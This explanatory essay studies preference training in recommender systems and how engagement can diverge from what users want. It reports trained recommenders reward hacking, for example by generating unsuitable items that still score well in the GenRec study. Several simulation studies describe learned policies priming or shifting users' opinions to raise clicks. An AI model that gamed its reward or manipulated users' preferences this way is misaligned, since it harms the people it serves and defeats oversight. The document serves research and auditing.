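JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, had similar trouble with invalid items. In *GenRec*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generative recommender with GRPO and a learned preference score. A relevance check sets the reward to zero for items unrelated to the user's interests. If the user clicked or bought a generated item, it receives the highest reward in its group. For example, if three items score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the user bought the first, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. An error in the reward model therefore cannot give an item the user chose a lower reward than the others in its group.

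Plain GRPO still made invalid items more common. The team then added a supervised term to the training loss, which rewards the model for giving high probability to items that users clicked or bought. This term keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour rather than to an earlier model, as a KL penalty would. The hit rate in the table is the share of tests in which the model's 50 suggestions included the item the user went on to choose.

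| Training | Invalid items | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.0% | 71.9% |
| GRPO | 6.0% | 72.5% |
| GRPO + supervised term | 2.7% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, no relevance check | 1.8% | 69.8% |
| GRPO + supervised term, no relevance check | 2.0% | 70.2% |

The two versions without the relevance check produced the fewest invalid items and had higher average preference scores than the model before reinforcement learning, but their hit rates were lower than that model's. Zou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy had learned to generate real products that scored well but did not suit the user.

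In advertising, the reward may not represent the user's preferences at all. In *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Kuaishou's advertising recommender to favour ads with a high expected revenue. They started from a model that already earned 2.80% more than the old system and compared three methods in live tests. DPO raised the gain to 3.16%, GRPO to 3.21%, and RSPO, their own variant of DPO, to 3.86%. RSPO compares each ad with all the lower-value ads in the list and gives more weight to mistakes that would do more damage to the ranking.

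RSPO also treats the reference model in an unusual way. Kuaishou updates the system continuously, so the recorded reference probabilities go out of date. If the policy has moved too far from them, RSPO drops the reference from training, whereas a KL penalty would pull the policy back hardest at that point. RSPO relies instead on the supervised training that runs alongside to stop the policy from drifting.

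Search engines can also learn from user feedback. According to *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026), Kuaishou's first generative shopping search, OneSearch, used a form of DPO that learns from whole ranked lists. Its successor drops the separate reward model, and *OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites reward hacking as one reason. The new reward combines direct user behaviour with a measure of how well each product matches the query. Without that measure, the system could earn a reward for showing a popular phone to someone searching for running shoes. Orders rose by 2.1% in live tests, but the team also changed how the system interprets queries, so the new reward may account for only part of the increase.

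### Small gains, large audiences

Headline results often compare a whole new recommender with an old one, so the gain from preference training alone is smaller than the reported gain. The table shows live gains over each company's previous system, before and after preference training.

| System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OneRec, with DPO | Watch time | +1.21% | +1.68% |
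| GenRec | Clicks | +8.5% | +9.5% |
| GenRec | Transactions | +7.3% | +8.7% |
| Kuaishou advertising, with RSPO | Revenue | +2.80% | +3.86% |

Preference training added about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The effects on time spent in an app are even smaller. Reinforcement learning with the P-Score increased time spent by 0.26% in Kuaishou's main app and 0.22% in Kuaishou Lite.

Such gains matter because Kuaishou's two apps have 400 million daily users. If each user spent an hour a day on them, a gain of 0.1% would add less than four seconds per person but 400,000 hours a day in total. A company that makes ten such improvements a year gains about 1%, and advertising revenue tends to rise with the time people spend.

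Large audiences also make the gains measurable. Suppose the standard deviation of the time people spend equals the average. Comparing two groups of 20 million users, each 5% of Kuaishou's total, then gives a standard error of about 0.03%, small enough to detect an effect of 0.1%. With two groups of 10,000 people, the standard error would be 1.4%, too large to detect the same effect. Outside researchers can therefore rarely check these results without a company's help. Most of Kuaishou's tests also lasted only a week, too short to show whether people were still using the app more a few months later.

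## Testing whether engagement matches what users want

Extra time in an app is a good result only if users are glad they spent it. A recommender trained on engagement can keep raising its reward after users have stopped benefiting, which is a form of reward over-optimisation. Developers of image generators can notice over-optimisation by looking at the pictures and seeing garish colours, but a log of viewing times doesn't show whether users regret the time they spent.

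Suppose a service tests two feeds. With feed A, the average user watches 10 items, each worth 1 to them after allowing for what else they could have done with the time. With feed B, they watch 30 items worth 0.2 each. Feed B gets more engagement in the live test (30 items versus 10) but gives the user less total value (6 versus 10), so a company that measures only engagement would launch B.

### An impulsive side and a reflective side

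In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how this can happen. In their model, the problem arises even though the company sincerely wants to please its users, because it treats what people do as what they want. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that someone takes the bowl away.

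Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. An item is worth v on average to the reflective side until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, it still has something to gain with probability q. Every item also means giving up W, the value of doing something else. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may get stuck there.

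A session therefore has a part that the user wants, followed by a tail that they don't:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With q = 0.9, v = 2, W = 1 and no impulsive pull (p = 0), the user watches 10 items and gains 10. Suppose the company then changes the feed and the average session grows to 14 items. If the new items hold the user's interest for longer (q of about 0.93), the gain rises to 14. If they only have more pull (p = 0.8), the user watches four items too many and the gain falls to 6. The average session is 14 items in both cases, so nobody can tell from session length alone whether the feed has become more valuable or more tempting.

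Tempting items can also be more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value rises with its pull, so that v = 2 + p:

| Pull (p) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.68 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 0.5 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

This has the same shape as the over-optimisation curve for reward models, with items viewed as the proxy. Value to users peaks at about 12 items, but a company that maximises engagement will aim for 29, where users gain almost nothing. If the pull is slightly stronger, users decide on reflection to stop opening the app, and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts. Real users differ, so a service would probably lose them gradually.

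Feed B could also get more engagement without any impulsive pull, if users need 30 items to get what they came for, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the most valuable one, it either has more pull or holds people's interest for longer with less valuable items. If no item has much pull and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. Whether engagement is a good proxy for value therefore depends on what a service shows, and finding out requires data as well as the model.

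The model also assumes that the reflective side's judgement is the user's real preference. And it leaves out habit, since what a user watches in the model doesn't change what they want later.

### What Twitter's users said about its ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users through a crowd-working site. For each person, a browser extension collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the team fetched the 10 newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and reported which emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the leaning and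 the hostility to the other side.

The newest-first feed is the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow, though Twitter's ranking may have influenced those choices over the years. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means Twitter's ranking had more of the measured quality.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
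| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people liked Twitter's choices slightly more than the newest-first feed, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. But they wanted the political tweets it picked less than those in the newest-first feed, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the service. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased engagement.

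With the ranking, readers reported more of every emotion in the survey, including anger, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether users come back.

The team then built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person said they wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they said no, then kept the top 10. This feed was bound to score well on people's ratings because it was built from them. The useful result is that it also had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

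But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and nearly all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People had chosen a calmer feed that was closer to their own views, and seeing it didn't significantly change how they felt about either side.

Changing how ties are broken seems to help. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the team had ordered those at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much rarer and the share of agreeable ones did not rise. The pool was also small, with only twenty tweets, half of them chosen by engagement, whereas a platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's US users overall, so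 the size of these effects may not carry over.

### Whose values X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the values that posts express. In September and October 2024, 715 US users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party, installed a browser extension that collected their algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. They also completed a survey about their own values, based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition and hedonism.

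A language model fine-tuned on human labels identified the values in each post. The team then estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of moving from the followed accounts into the For You feed. Finally, they correlated each person's ranking of the values with the feed's, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

The posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. X's promotion of those posts had a correlation of −0.15. It favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. The results differed by party and by type of engagement:

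| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. X's heavy weight on replies may have led its ranking to show them more posts to argue with. Democrats' replies matched their values less closely than Republicans' replies did, which would explain the party difference.

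The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on participants' own behaviour covers 961 interactions from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement overall, the estimate depends on about 65 replies. No one changed the weight on replies to see what happened, and the paper leaves that causal test to future work, although some of the researchers call the weight "the smoking gun" in an article republished by Stuff. A replication found the party gap again, with −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, but only the mismatch for Democrats appeared both times. X has also changed how it treats replies since 2024.

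Holding a value is also different from wanting to read about it. Someone who cares about security may not want a feed full of crime reports, and a devoted parent may use X to follow football. Milli and colleagues tested more directly whether a feed suits its users by asking people whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown. But labelling values lets researchers assess many more posts, because they don't have to ask anyone about each one.

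### Asking people to build a feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) had people rank posts themselves. Americans aged 18 to 24 spent a minute scrolling through eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided 10 coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged with posts from those sources more than with others.

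In interviews, 20 of the participants built a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative). They then saw the same posts ranked by total engagement. Most preferred their own version, which put more trustworthy sources at the top, and one called the engagement feed a "war zone". Four participants built feeds similar to the engagement feed. Two of them were deliberately thinking like a company trying to keep users on the site, while the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable.

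The feeds that participants built mixed left and right about as evenly as the engagement feed, so this study did not find the rise in agreeable content that Milli and colleagues found. The results may differ because participants in this study were choosing for someone else, from a deliberately balanced set of posts, while explaining their choices to an interviewer. People may recommend balance to others more readily than they choose it for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap between words and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded people without one.

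### Reasons to trust behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their survey answers, because a survey answer has no consequences for the person giving it. People may describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Netflix's customers rated documentaries above comedies, but it would be odd to conclude that they made a mistake every time they watched a comedy.

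Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested what happens when a recommender follows people's ideals. They trained one model to predict which articles a person would actually want to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. In the main experiment, with 6,488 people, the two models recommended different articles for 2,504 of those in the comparison. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it.

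| Response | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again, out of 7 | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more per month for the "ideal" recommendations. This is good evidence that clicks and enjoyment miss something people care about. But a recommendation only helps someone who follows it. Counting a rating of 1, the lowest on the scale, as zero, the average benefit is 2.91 for the "ideal" article and 2.20 for the "actual" one. Multiplying each by the share of people who chose to read the article gives 1.16 and 1.14, which are nearly equal. This arithmetic is rough, since a seven-point scale doesn't measure quantity and people who decline an article may do something better with their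 time.

The result also depends on which question users are asked. A developer who asks about enjoyment will pick the "actual" model, and one who asks whether people feel better off will pick the "ideal" one. The answers to both questions are stated preferences, so a developer who decides to rely on stated preferences still has to choose what to ask.

It is also hard to get people to answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), a paper on the research news service POPROX, describes surveys as a way to learn about readers who leave few other signals. The team asks only one question about each topic to keep the surveys short. When the paper was written, it was still investigating whether it would have to pay readers to answer.

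Another objection to ranking by stated values is that it is paternalistic. A nurse who says on Sunday that she wants science programmes may want silly videos after a night shift, and a service that withholds them is overriding her choice with its own idea of what she wants. Ranking by stated values could also narrow what people see. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a real danger, although he guessed that many people do want variety.

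Engagement and what users want do not always conflict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender that learned from satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day live test on 5.1% of traffic, both satisfaction and watch time rose. A week is too short to support the paper's claim of "sustained user value", but the result fits the part of the model's curve where engagement and value rise together. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that retention can improve when ranking uses surveys about single items.

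These objections apply more to using surveys to control a feed than to using them to check one. A survey in an audit doesn't override anyone's choices, and if a change leads people to watch more but report being less satisfied, the company has a reason to investigate before launching it.

### Checks with platform access

An auditor inside the company can combine surveys with randomised tests. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out whether a service is gaining engagement at its users' expense:

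- **Compare engagement with satisfaction across many live tests.** If the changes that raise viewing tend to lower satisfaction, the company should rely less on engagement.
- **Plot satisfaction against session length.** In the model, satisfaction eventually falls in long sessions if the impulsive pull outlasts the reflective side's interest (p greater than q), and eventually rises if it does not.
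- **Ask how long people meant to stay.** If they wanted 10 items and watched 14, the four extra items imply a pull of 0.8. The target should not be zero, though. In the table above, users gained most when they watched about two items more than they wanted, and an app that nobody opens causes no regret at all.
- **Count the people as well as the minutes.** Suppose sessions grow from 10 items to 15 while the number of daily users falls from 100 to 80. Total viewing still rises, from 1,000 items to 1,200, and hides the loss of a fifth of the users.
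- **Interrupt the feed.** Show a random group a suggested break, or turn off autoplay for them. If many leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip probably has more pull.

An auditor needs about 480 independent survey ratings of each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, like the one for political tweets. Detecting a difference of 0.06 takes about 4,400 ratings of each feed. Several ratings from one person are not independent. The auditor should also check who answered.

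### Checks without platform access

Researchers outside a platform can recruit users, collect their feeds with a browser extension and mix those posts with a newest-first selection, as Milli and colleagues did. They should ask users about each post without revealing which feed it came from. They should also report results for politics separately from other subjects, because results can improve slightly overall while getting worse on one subject. Re-ranking the same posts by users' answers then shows which posts a feed based on stated preferences would add or remove, including those expressing views the user disagrees with.

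Asking people for a general opinion of their feed is not enough, because they can misjudge it. Participants in the X study thought that the feed promoted their values. The correlations they perceived averaged 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats, but the measured correlations were negative for both. Outside auditors can compare the For You feed with posts from followed accounts, but not with the much larger set of posts from strangers that the ranking system evaluated and left out, because they can't collect those posts. Unless the service lets users choose their feed, auditors also usually can't assign people to different rankings at random, so it is easier for them to show that a feed differs from what its users want than to show why.

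## Testing whether a recommender changes its users' preferences

An audit that compares a feed with what its users want doesn't test whether the feed has changed what they want. If months of recommendations have moved users' preferences toward what the feed shows, the feed may pass the audit because of that change.

Take again the viewer who wants more cooking videos after a month of them. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

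- The person's preferences shifted.
- The recommender caused the shift, which would not have happened with other recommendations.
- Training selected for the shift, so the policy shows cooking videos partly because the change they cause brings in more reward.

Measuring users' preferences before and after they use a recommender is enough to show a shift. Preferences also change on their own, so showing that the recommender caused the shift usually takes an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds. Showing that training selected for the shift requires working out what the policy would have learned if its recommendations could not change users' preferences. Researchers can remove this effect in a simulation and retrain the policy, but they cannot do so with real users.

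### What counts as manipulation

Researchers disagree about which kinds of influence deserve the name. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the definitions by four properties:

| Property | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user would raise the system's reward in training | A system can have an incentive and never act on it |
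| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned how the influence would serve its objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them | Users may know that a recommender is at work but not how it chooses |
| Harm | The user ends up worse off than without the influence | Someone has to decide which changes are bad, and compared with what |

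Without intent, the definition of manipulation would include a recommender that tries items at random and happens to hit on a harmful one. Without harm, it would include a program that picks maths exercises, since it works by changing what students believe. Carroll and colleagues use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not agree. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), on how the European law should define manipulation, warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which is a good proxy but sometimes misleads.

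Harm is the hardest part to define because it depends on what the recommender is compared with. People's preferences might develop differently with a newest-first feed, a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no app at all, and some of those "natural" changes might also be bad.

Definitions of manipulation combine the properties differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, requires covert steering towards a hidden objective. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) count any change in users' preferences during use that increases clicks or revenue, whatever caused the system to behave that way. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition confuses manipulation with influence.

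A useful middle course is to ask whether a system influences users because doing so raises the reward. Answering this requires establishing the third claim about cooking videos, but not judging whether the influence is harmful or what users know. Showing that the influence is harmful then takes a separate argument.

### Ten recommendations

Suppose a recommender will show a user ten items. It can choose items that the user clicks half the time, for an expected 5 clicks. Or it can start with three priming items, which the user clicks only 20% of the time but which change the user's interests. Each of the other seven items then has an 80% chance of a click, for an expected 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.2 clicks in total.

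| Expected clicks after | 3 items | 6 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Priming, then new interests | 0.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

A learner that maximizes total clicks over all ten items will settle on priming if it tries priming often enough to detect the gain in clicks. If it counts only the next click, it will pick the familiar item every time, because that item has a 0.5 chance of a click and the alternative has 0.2, and its objective gives it no incentive to explore priming.

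Between these extremes, whether priming scores higher depends on the discount on later clicks. If each click counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the discounted total is 3.58 with priming and 3.26 without it. At 0.8, the totals are 2.11 with priming and 2.23 without it. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and the session-level music recommender both add up discounted later rewards, so they have an incentive to prime users wherever suitable priming items exist.

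Nothing in the arithmetic makes the change a bad one. Three dry introductory lectures before an absorbing course would give the same numbers.

### Hidden incentives

Training a recommender only to predict the next click may not stop it from changing its users' preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system which predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by understanding its users better or by making them easier to predict. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learning method would tend to find that behaviour given enough training, and *pursued* if the system does it. Training on only the next click is supposed to keep the incentive to change users from being revealed.

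One test used a small game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect, and ordinary learners did.

The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner was still trained only on the current round, but the selection step favoured those whose earlier moves were now increasing their rewards.

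Cooperation also arose without selection over a longer period. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation is correlated with good scores even when it lowers the current one. This correlation misled Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, in three of five runs without any population. In those runs, Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, although it was set to ignore future scores.

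In a toy news recommender, Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and that people who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training made more accurate predictions than ordinary training and changed users' interests faster and further. When the two methods were equally accurate, it caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak learners could not discover how to improve their predictions by changing users' interests. Because the simulation was built so that interests would change, the experiment shows only that population-based training increased the change.

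They also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This mostly fixed the problem in the game but did not work well in the news recommender.

Companies also select among recommenders by testing several versions live and launching the one that people use most. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning of this kind could favour long-term influence on users, even if every model predicts only short-term behaviour. In a four-week test, for example, the winning version may have raised use partly by shifting users' preferences.

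### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, locate the problem in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The route that a developer intends is

recommendation → click → reward

but there is a second one:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

The diagram shows opinions separately from the click log because the log does not contain them. Suppose Alice and Bob both clicked the same three articles on student politics, Alice out of interest and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article on national politics.

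Tampering is *learnable*, in their terms, if the recommender can affect users' opinions and gains reward by doing so. A policy *exploits* tampering if, for some user history, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect opinions. This definition makes precise the claim that training selected for the shift in opinions.

Remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function mostly do not apply to a recommender that changes its users' preferences, because its reward function still counts clicks correctly.

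Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and three news sources (left, centre and right). The "strong left" user clicks left-wing articles 40% of the time and the others 10%. Whenever a user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking their own side's articles goes up, to a maximum of 75%. A Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations to each user and learned to maximise total clicks.

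For roughly the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. Each right-wing article initially gets an expected 0.3 fewer clicks from the strong left user than a left-wing article would, but it makes later left-wing articles more attractive to that user. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom opposing articles did not polarise, got centrist articles. The pattern also held for partisan users who were not included in training.

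This is the priming plan from the ten-item example, and a standard algorithm found it without being given any information about polarisation. But the researchers had built in the rule that made the plan work. They based the rule on studies in which seeing opposing views sometimes made people more partisan, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

The gain from tampering was also small. A crude policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on tampering when a safer policy was nearly as good. A company might be reassured that it could give up the tampering and lose little reward.

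### The Mirror benchmark

Zhu and colleagues built a more general test, called Mirror, which compares recommenders on simulated users:

1. Show each simulated user every item alone, before any recommendations, and record the chance of a click as the initial preference.
2. Collect training data with simple policies, some of which follow the initial preferences while others go after clicks.
3. Train each recommender on the data and let it interact with the same users.
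4. Measure how often they click, what share of the clicks go to their initial favourites, and how far their list of favourites has changed.

The benchmark also covers influence within a single list. A slow, cheap journey looks better beside one that is slower and dearer, even if nobody picks the third option. This is the decoy effect. The score for a list is

exp( max[0, (F₀ − F) / (F₀ + F)] + max[0, (C − C₀) / (C + C₀)] )

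where F is the share of clicks on favourites, C is the click rate, and F₀ and C₀ are the same quantities when the list follows the user's initial preferences. If a new order raises the click rate from 20% to 25% and lowers the share on favourites from 80% to 60%, the score is 1.29. A score of 1 means no manipulation by this measure.

In a simulation of longer sessions, a policy that planned ahead got fewer clicks in the first nine rounds than one that followed users' initial preferences, but more from the tenth round on. Over 20 rounds, the planning policy had a click rate of 38.6%, compared with 36.3% for the other policy. Only 28% of its clicks were on users' initial favourites, compared with 67% for the other policy.

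A network trained only to predict the next click came close to the planner, with a click rate of 38.3% and 32% on favourites. Half of its training data came from the planner, and it used users' recent clicks. So a one-step learner may learn to behave like a long-horizon system from that system's logs.

In the same simulation, better items took up less of a user's time, so the planner got its extra clicks by moving users towards topics with better items. Mirror still counts this as manipulation because its definition leaves out harm.

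Another test used a click model trained on logs from the games company NetEase. In the last column, 0 means the ranked favourites are the same as at the start, and 1 means they are entirely different.

| Policy | Click rate | Clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial preferences | 43.8% | 100% | 0.650 |
| Click predictor, history not updated | 45.7% | 69.5% | 0.756 |
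| Click predictor, history updated | 49.5% | 61.1% | 0.769 |
| Reinforcement learning on clicks | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.774 |

No people took part in these experiments. The "users" are neural networks that imitate logged behavior, yet Zhu and colleagues conclude from the results that "real users can be manipulated". Most of the measured shift also occurred under the policy that only followed initial preferences. The click model takes past clicks as an input, so almost any clicking changes its apparent preferences. The extra shift under reinforcement learning is 0.124, and switching from a fixed to an updated history adds only 0.013.

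### Experiments on people

The largest experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content but, as Gauthier and colleagues recount, the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

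In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people real videos on a site built to look like YouTube. Slanting the recommendations to one side also had limited effects on their policy views. The exposures were short, so the experiments cannot rule out slower change.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points.

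| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has an unfavourable view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Lack of data doesn't explain the difference, because the group that started with the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the group that started without it. The change in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

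In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change with 1,256 users of X. A browser extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts. Software picked out political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them down for some people and up for others. After ten days, those who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

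### How the null and positive results fit together

Removing an algorithm does not necessarily undo its earlier effects. The Meta experiment removed ranked feeds from people who had been using them, and removing X's algorithm from its existing users had no detectable effect either.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer by news organisations. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and turning it off does not undo those follows. The team found that a chronological feed would show these users 28% more posts by conservative activists than it would show users who had never switched.

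This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that make them easier to influence. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry. But the team could not measure every trait that might matter, such as how much people like to be in control.

The studies also measured different things. Neither switch on X changed people's party or their dislike of the other side, which agrees with the Meta result. Opinions about a current war or court case are probably less settled than party loyalty, so seven weeks may be enough to change them.

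Piccardi and colleagues did change users' feelings about the other party, but they moved only one kind of post. Replacing a whole algorithm changes the amount of news, entertainment and activism at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Platforms and years also differ, so a null result on Facebook in 2020 may not hold on X in 2023.

Together, the experiments show that a feed can change people's opinions and whom they choose to follow. They don't show that X's algorithm promoted activists *because* the resulting change in users would bring more engagement later. Ranking by immediate engagement could have had the same effect.

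### Feedback loops

A recommender also learns from the behaviour it has caused. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied this on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until it had shown each user one.

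In a sample of 200,000 people, those assigned to the campaign spent 14.8% more time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.2% more overall, although only 18% of those assigned had received a reminder. The effect outlasted the campaign: total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it could not correct the estimate. The reminders revealed the interest, and the system adjusted the feed. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations was 3.9% larger for games and 2.5% larger for anime than in the control group, and 2.4% smaller for books. Categories that celebrity fans already liked tended to gain most. The researchers argue that the effect of a persuasive message should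 have faded, and that novelty should have affected only the reminders themselves.

Random assignment makes it clear that the campaign raised later use, but it is less clear how. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, which would be surprising if the system had discovered that users liked celebrities. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so extra night-time use might by itself change the mix of videos. People who stayed up late for a week may also have formed a habit. And users watched a larger fraction of what the app recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations improved or that users wanted to watch more.

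If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender found a taste that was already there and did not create one.

Ranking can also change what people post. European political parties told Facebook that it had changed their own posts. An experiment that changes one person's feed misses this effect because everyone else still writes for the algorithm. Suppose ranking leads people to raise the share of angry posts from 10% to 20%, and then fills 30% of the feed with them. Moving one user to a chronological feed lowers the share of angry posts that user sees from 30% to 20%. Removing the ranking for everybody might eventually lower it to 10%, in which case the experiment would capture only half of the effect. To measure the rest, a platform would have to vary the ranking across whole communities, so that the change affects both the people who write posts and the people who read them.

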